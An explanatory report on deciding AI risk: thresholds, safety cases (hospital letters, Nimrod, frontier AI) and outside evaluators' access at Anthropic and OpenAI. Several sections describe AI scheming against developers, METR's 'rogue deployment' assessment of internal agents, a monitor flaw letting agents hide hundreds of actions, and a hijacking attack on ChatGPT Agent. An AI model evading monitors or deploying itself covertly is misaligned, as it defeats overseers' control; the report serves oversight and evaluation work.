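Tests can estimate a risk, but people have to decide whether it is worth taking. Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. It treats a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an organisation must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

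The hospital needs a similar limit for its letters. Suppose it sends 40,000 a year, and an audit finds a serious error, such as a wrong dose, in 2% of those that doctors write unaided. At that rate, 800 letters a year would contain a serious error. The hospital could require the tool to match this rate or to halve it, and no test can show which limit is right. In this example, the medical director sets the limit at 2%.

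The people who choose the limit may not be the ones who bear the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with policies for keeping the risks of their most advanced AI at an acceptable level. Each company writes its own policy, so it decides what level is acceptable. Transformer argues that no developer should have the final say on whether its model is safe to release.

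### Pass marks and thresholds

The simplest way to decide is to set a pass mark before the test and approve the system if it reaches that mark. Everyone can see whether it did, and a manager in a hurry can't easily reinterpret a poor result.

The pass mark has to allow for chance, though. Suppose the hospital checks 500 finished letters from a trial and approves the tool if no more than five contain a serious error. A tool with a true error rate of 2%, at the limit, would pass only about 7% of the time. But a tool with a rate of 1% would fail about 38% of the time. The hospital would have to check more letters to approve more of the good tools without approving more of the bad ones. A pass mark also covers only what the test measures, and a supplier that knows the mark may improve that one number and neglect everything else.

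A threshold can instead trigger extra safeguards. UK government guidance from 2023 describes companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific precautions at each one, and being prepared to pause if they are not in place. The hospital could, for example, require a pharmacist to read every letter if more than 1% of drafts omit an allergy. This approach suits systems in which the same ability is both useful and dangerous, since the developer may not want to remove it.

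OpenAI used a threshold this way in August 2026, when it determined that its Astra model might have a critical level of cybersecurity ability. It then required its strictest security for all work with Astra, and a significant number of projects had to wait until they met the new standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI acted without proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, which is sensible when a late response could be harmful.

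Thresholds are harder to apply when people disagree about whether a system has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold of two years of AI progress in one year. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had crossed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. There is no settled way to measure a year of AI progress.

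OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because the figures come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

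### A safety case for the letter tool

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The report can include pass marks and thresholds, but its author also has to explain why they are the right ones.

The case starts with a top claim that names the place, the users and the limit. For the letter tool, this claim could be: "When doctors on this hospital's adult medical wards use the tool and sign every letter, no more than 2% of letters will contain a serious error." The author then divides this into smaller claims that someone can check.

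| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 3% of drafts contain a serious error | Doctors and pharmacists find 30 faulty drafts among 1,000 from silent running | Next year's patients and records resemble the sample | The supplier changes the model, or a new kind of ward starts using it |
| Doctors correct most of these drafts before signing | In a trial, doctors catch 140 of 200 planted errors | Real errors are as easy to spot, and doctors keep reading carefully | A later check finds that doctors catch fewer than a third |
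| No group of patients faces a much higher risk | Reviewers count errors separately for groups such as patients on ten or more drugs | The sample has enough patients in each group | One group's letters exceed the limit |
| The hospital would notice a rise in errors and stop | Staff audit signed letters every month and have practised working without the tool | The audits continue when the wards are busy | Staff skip the audits, or nobody has the authority to switch the tool off |

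The first two rows give an estimate to compare with the limit. If 3% of drafts are faulty and doctors miss 30% of those, 0.9% of letters will go out with a serious error, or 360 a year. At the less favourable end of each 95% confidence interval, the figures are 4.1% and 36%, which gives about 1.5%, still below the 2% limit.

But real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, because a language model's mistakes often read smoothly. If doctors caught only 30% of real errors, 2.1% of letters would be wrong and the top claim would fail. The argument depends heavily on the second row, so the hospital would learn more from having a second doctor recheck signed letters than from testing another thousand drafts.

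Meeting the limit would not satisfy ALARP if a cheap precaution could still prevent many errors. Suppose 40% of the remaining 360 faulty letters are among the 4,000 for patients who take the most drugs. Suppose also that a pharmacist who spent ten minutes on each of those 4,000 letters would catch two-thirds of the errors in them. At £40 an hour, the hospital would pay about £27,000 a year to prevent 96 serious errors, or about £280 each. It would find it hard to argue that this cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

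The table also omits the privacy of patients' records and what happens to a patient who goes home without a letter because the tool was down. The project team is likely to overlook such gaps, so the hospital should ask someone outside the team to look for them.

### Nuclear plants, oil platforms and the Nimrod

Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. British nuclear operators have long had to justify the safety of their plants to a regulator. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation, and the government made this a legal requirement in 1992. Sujan et al. (2016) describe safety cases as an accepted way for organisations in such industries to show that their risk management is disciplined.

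Britain's Ministry of Defence also used safety cases for its aircraft, including the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case should have prevented the accident. According to the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*, it had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

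Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people who should have been looking for hazards were documenting a conclusion they had already reached, and the work became a "tick-box" exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that he found similar faults in the ministry's other safety cases. Many of these safety cases were too long and obscure and did not concentrate on the major hazards, and the ministry routinely gave the work to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports his conclusion that the system had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

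Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's text of his later speech, *“PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*. Many aimed to clarify responsibility and simplify procedures. Cullen had already warned in a rail inquiry that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes.

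The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases more generally, and Sujan et al. cite her work among studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson disputes her apparent suggestion that companies favour safety cases for commercial reasons. He replies that safety cases were neither cheap nor easy for companies, which had to take much more responsibility for managing their own risks. That answers the charge of self-interest, but it doesn't show that safety cases prevent accidents. Evidence that they do would be hard to collect, because major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison between sites with and without safety cases.

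### Safety cases for advanced AI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on what a safety case for a very capable model would have to prove. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), which has a co-author from the institute, outlines an argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against its developers.

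A later outline from AISI, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), applies the idea to a model trained through debate between AI systems. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to an equilibrium, a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small, stated share of cases.
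3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The argument also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. The fourth claim restricts where a developer could use the argument. A low error rate may be tolerable if each mistake spoils only one experiment, but not if a single mistake could cause a disaster.

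On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more immediate use for safety cases. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new abilities make AI harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants. The proposal does not cover the use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

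The document would cover alignment training (which teaches the model to act as people intend), containment and monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the company would then review it:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
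- Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is a good response to the Nimrod review because it makes one person responsible for doubting the conclusion. The plan to pause is also useful because it settles in advance what happens if the argument fails. But the leaders with vetoes all work for a company under pressure to release its next model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the full list good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

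In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

### Assessing companies instead of models

A safety case for one training run can miss risks that depend on how a company uses all its models, including those it has not released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore assesses companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

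Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself, and the companies had no right to approve it. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

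METR looked at whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised its findings under three headings:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents could take.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt them.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

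METR acknowledges that, before approving the use of its private information, a company could withdraw from the pilot without the public knowing. It also acknowledges that it mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and that it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learn something about the four companies as a group but little about which one manages the risk best.

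### Should evidence come before verification?

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that plans to verify safety cases are premature. She focuses on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and considers companies' current claims about this risk too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She also says no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

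For example, an outsider can't test the claim "our monitoring is robust", but could test "our monitor flagged 190 of 200 planted violations, and staff responded to each alert within 30 minutes".

Cotra wants companies to publish much more evidence of this kind. She also wants outside investigators to form and test their own hypotheses, as scientists do, instead of checking a list of the company's claims. She wants them to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, for three reasons. Rival companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, which seldom give enough detail to copy the methods. Independent scientists need the evidence to help set standards, and they have less to gain than company staff from moving fast. Published evidence also lets readers judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly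 one.

She accepts that investigators can't publish everything. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, she and her co-investigators described their methods but did not release their prompts or code. Some details would reveal trade secrets, and others might help an attacker. Published tests can also end up in training data.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that people discover vague claims by writing the argument down. The hospital's claim that "a doctor checks every letter" sounds reassuring until its author has to give evidence for it in the table and ask how many errors the doctors catch. An investigator who starts without such an argument may produce findings that are interesting but irrelevant to the decision.

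This is a good reason to start writing a safety case early, but not to trust one just because it exists. The Nimrod safety case was also written down in full, and its errors survived because too few people wanted to find them. Cotra's proposal would help by giving the evidence to readers with no stake in the conclusion. OpenAI's guidelines only partly meet that standard. OpenAI would reportedly publish what it learns from serious incidents but open the safety cases themselves to internal oversight bodies and auditors. To meet Cotra's standard, it would also have to publish the dissent report and as much of the evidence behind each case as it safely could.

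## What access and independence do outside evaluators have?

Cotra wants investigators to publish as much evidence as possible, but the developer usually decides what they see. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers have mostly set the terms of access in individual contracts that the public rarely gets to read. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed many of the terms under which outside evaluators now work inside the companies. Both arrangements go further than most earlier ones, but METR appears to have much more freedom at Anthropic than any evaluator has at OpenAI.

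### From queries to conversations with staff

An evaluator with no special access can send inputs to a product and examine its outputs. That is enough to show that a fault exists, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with commercial face software. But the outputs come from the whole product, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a filter blocked a dangerous reply.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What may stay hidden |
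| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries to a released product | How it responds to the inputs the evaluator tries | Whether safe answers come from the model or from a filter |
| Unreleased versions with the safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
| Weights | Whether more training brings out hidden abilities, and what the activations suggest | Why the model behaves as it does |
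| Training data, code and records | Whether training rewarded a fault | How staff use the model and respond to warnings |
| Internal logs and documents | What the model has done inside the company, and whether the safeguards worked | Anything nobody recorded |
| Conversations with staff | Which records exist, and what worries the people who know the system best | Whether their accounts are accurate |

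Evaluators don't always gain access in this order. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models, for example, but not the company's internal records.

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began as a team, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the centre's warning that nobody could reliably judge the launch version's dangerous abilities until the centre had tested that version and trained it further itself. Someone who stole the model's weights could do the same training, so a test without it may underestimate the danger.

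Knowing how a product is built also helps evaluators. OpenAI gave the US government's testers at CAISI early access to its ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand the system's architecture before they attacked the released version. They found two security flaws and at first thought the product's defences made both useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking agents, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

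Evaluators get different evidence from documents and from staff. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A company can't easily tailor a document it wrote before anyone planned a review, but it can word a written answer carefully. In interviews, evaluators can follow up on a vague reply immediately, and may hear about a problem they hadn't thought to ask about.

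### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence readers can place in their conclusions. The levels don't measure the company's safety, so a company could get a highly critical report at a high level or a highly favorable one at a low level.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and his co-authors placed the best practice of January 2026 at AAL-1, which they recommend as a starting point for frontier AI developers generally. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That level requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors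 could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The Hugging Face investigation shows why that is difficult. The investigators noticed gaps in the data OpenAI had given them and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Nothing suggests that OpenAI hid the missing records. But an auditor who wants to rule out deception has to find such gaps without help and confirm that the model under test is the one the company uses.

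Several people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work and influence if developers adopted it. The proposal's main distinction is still useful for judging the new programmes, because an evaluator can have deep access to one system but know little about the rest of the company.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the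 models' architecture.

Anthropic is especially worried about sharing architectural details because evaluators may also work with its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers with other projects at Anthropic can't see their work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer colleagues who can check the team's reasoning against the full evidence.

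METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work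 and establish a relationship with the company. Requiring approval may be a sensible way to catch beginners' mistakes, but Anthropic could catch them by commenting on drafts, without the power to block publication.

Anthropic lists independence among the qualities it wants in an evaluator, which includes owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially. METR meets this condition more clearly than the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is another of the evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

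METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. In the second, METR found that Anthropic was close to its own warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, so METR was evidently able to publish a less favorable conclusion than the company's own. But neither review clearly shows what employee-like access adds, because METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports on narrower terms, and most of the 11 weeks of work behind the November review came before the October announcement.

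### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internals. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says that what assessors receive depends on their task and can include source code, training data, versions of models saved during training, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible for the work.

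Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. Its team will assess four claims, which thezvi reproduces from OpenAI's announcement:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI would be able to detect this.

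The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models that might secretly work against OpenAI |
| Staff contacts | Staff may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves contacts, and Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with other staff |
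| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, generally, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds because sharing is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property |
| Publication | METR decides, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with a restriction on what Apollo learns from staff |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
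| Comment on redactions | METR can state whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo can publish a fact it learns from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo needs one of these before it can publish this. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

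This rule has a reasonable justification, since employees can be wrong and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But OpenAI also chooses whom Apollo can freely talk to, so it influences both what Apollo hears and what Apollo can repeat. The rule would be less of a problem if Apollo could choose its own contacts.

The other three assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and has reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in some of OpenAI's alignment tests, using only models, documents and researchers that the company has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire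 will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. This looks much like contract work to thezvi. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check in the same sense as the other three assessments.

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying those questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than this proposal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

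OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. That is a fair defence of the programme as a set of focused studies. But OpenAI's assessors generally can't follow a problem from one training run into another, or ask someone they don't know on another team about it, as an employee could.

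OpenAI has loosened some terms since the summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one person for three weeks to test its monitoring. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and their OpenAI devices stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo, by contrast, can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

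METR's work at Anthropic comes close to assurance level AAL-2 because the team has broad access and can examine the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's assessments involve deeper access than AAL-1 but a narrow view of the company.

Other developers' known arrangements are looser. METR has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and xAI has given it free access to models. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how to carry it out.

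### Small teams, revocable access and closeness

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Krell responds that those banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

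He is right that six people can't establish that a company is free of serious faults, but they can still find some. The two researchers at OpenAI in the summer found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. As with red teaming, a lack of findings proves little unless readers know what the team examined. METR and Apollo have promised to describe the limits of their work.

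Evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess is harder to fix by adding staff. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI often approves each member of the team too, according to Mother Jones. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but a developer that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back.

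Governments can also interrupt access. The Trump administration blocked US developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models and lifted the block only on 11 October, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

There is already some evidence that evaluators' wish to keep access affects what they write. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after comments from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This case shows that a company can influence a report without having a veto or asking for anything improper.

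Working in the same office for months could add to this pressure, since it is harder to publish a harsh judgement of people one knows personally. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new person would need time to learn the company's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, in either direction, and standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

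### Legitimate secrets and control of findings

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A report that explained how to get around a monitor would help attackers, and a rival could save months of work by copying details of a training method. Evaluators can also lose information by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff must log in to most services from approved devices, and researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

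The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. The amount of computing power a company uses for a training run, for example, would interest its rivals and anyone trying to judge how fast its models will improve. Developers and evaluators have therefore argued over control of the evaluators' reports. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly supported evaluators' independence in September, but according to Reuters' sources, both were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

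Redactions do less damage when the evaluator has read the hidden text and can tell readers whether it matters. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, but they don't have to rely on the developer's word alone. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, staff member Sato listed what the public version left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

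A power to block whole reports would do much more harm. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious fault in 30. If developers block 20 of those 30 reports, readers will see 80 reports, 10 of which describe a serious fault. The apparent rate of serious faults will be 12.5% instead of 30%, even if every published report is accurate. Readers who knew that 100 assessments had taken place could treat the 20 missing reports as a warning, so companies should announce each assessment when it starts. This would also prevent the kind of silent withdrawal that METR's spring pilot allowed.

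When information must stay private, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, while the public gets a redacted version. A regulator with the full report could check whether the company had used secrecy to protect private information or to hide a bad result. This would distinguish the two motives better than any promise in the evaluator's contract with the company.

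### Harms that the new programmes leave out

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The new programmes do best on the first point. Evaluators can examine training and internal use, where several of the failures of 2026 began, and METR can choose what to examine at Anthropic. OpenAI's assessors could miss a danger outside their assigned subjects. Whether the programmes protect the public more than they protect the companies depends largely on what evaluators can publish. METR's publication terms at Anthropic are strong and SecureBio's are weak. The strength of Apollo's will depend on how often OpenAI redacts evidence or refuses to confirm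 what staff have said.

Both companies do badly on outside evaluation of everyday harms. Their most detailed arrangements concern models that escape control or help people build weapons. None of the assignments described above covers discrimination in hiring or bad medical advice, which already affect many more people. Developers could invite specialists in these subjects on the same terms. For now, the public depends mostly on uninvited researchers to study these harms.

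### Researchers without an invitation

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a popular chatbot tells people with heart attack symptoms to wait. The researchers create accounts and plan to send 5,000 messages posing as patients. The company's automated filters may flag this as abuse. If the company closes the accounts after 1,200 messages, the team loses most of its sample, and the results could be misleadingly good if the team tested the easy cases first. The researchers also risk a legal dispute if the company's terms of service forbid the deception or this kind of testing.

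In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter arguing that rules against misuse were discouraging legitimate safety research, because researchers feared that companies would ban their accounts or take legal action. The signatories included Deb Raji, who had worked on the follow-up to *Gender Shades*. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* notes that OpenAI had recently described The New York Times' search for copyright problems in ChatGPT as "hacking".

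The letter called for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow set rules. The rules might require researchers to use only their own accounts, leave other people's data alone and report a dangerous flaw privately before they publish it. For the chatbot study, the company would also need a way to register the researchers' accounts so its filters did not close them. But registration could reveal the test to the company or the model, so the researchers should repeat some of the messages from ordinary accounts.

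The signatories also wanted a direct way to report flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said that researchers could have an effect only through "gotcha" moments, when they caught a company out in public. A private channel would let the company fix a dangerous flaw before criminals learned of it. The channel would need a deadline after which the researcher could publish. Otherwise, the company could keep the flaw quiet by never replying.

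A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, or another business whose data the researcher reaches by accident, and the company can withdraw it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore asks both policymakers and developers to create safe harbours. It would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, so that careless testing can still be punished. The incidents of 2026, in which evaluators' own tests reached outside organisations, support that condition. But it could exclude a journalist or a small research group that does careful work but can't afford formal accreditation, so lawmakers would do better to base the protection on how people test than on their credentials.

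## What does the law require, and have legal checks worked?

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to let evaluators work inside the company, so either could stop inviting them. A legal duty would remove that choice, but lawmakers would have to decide who must be checked, by whom and against what standard. Banks and medical device makers have worked under such rules for years.

### Validation in banks

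Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much money to hold against losses and which payments look suspicious. US regulators issued guidance on checking these models in 2011, and examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three parts of validation:

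- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator examines the model's design, data and assumptions.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 300 do. If defaults were independent, chance would seldom move the total by more than about 30, so the validator has to work out whether the model is wrong or a recession hit many borrowers at once.

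The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, the independence to stay objective and the influence to get it changed. They can be the bank's own staff, independent of the model's developers but not of the bank. Under the 2011 guidance, validators were generally supposed to have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result. The new guidance puts less weight on this separation and states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its staff. That is reasonable in principle, but examiners can check reporting lines much more easily than they can judge how rigorous a review was.

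Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. In urgent cases, a bank can use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

Regulators will no longer criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. Many banks relied heavily on the 2011 guidance, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes, and will probably keep their old routines. More importantly, the new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which regulators consider too new and fast-changing. A bank therefore has detailed advice on validating a credit score but not on validating an agent that handles customers' complaints. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it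 plans to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

### Evidence for medical devices

The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, asks for more evidence when a device is riskier or newer. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The riskiest devices need full approval, which usually involves clinical trials. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers of AI devices use test data separate from the training data, report results with margins of error for relevant patient groups, and show that the intended users can operate the device safely. Manufacturers can get some later changes to a device approved in advance.

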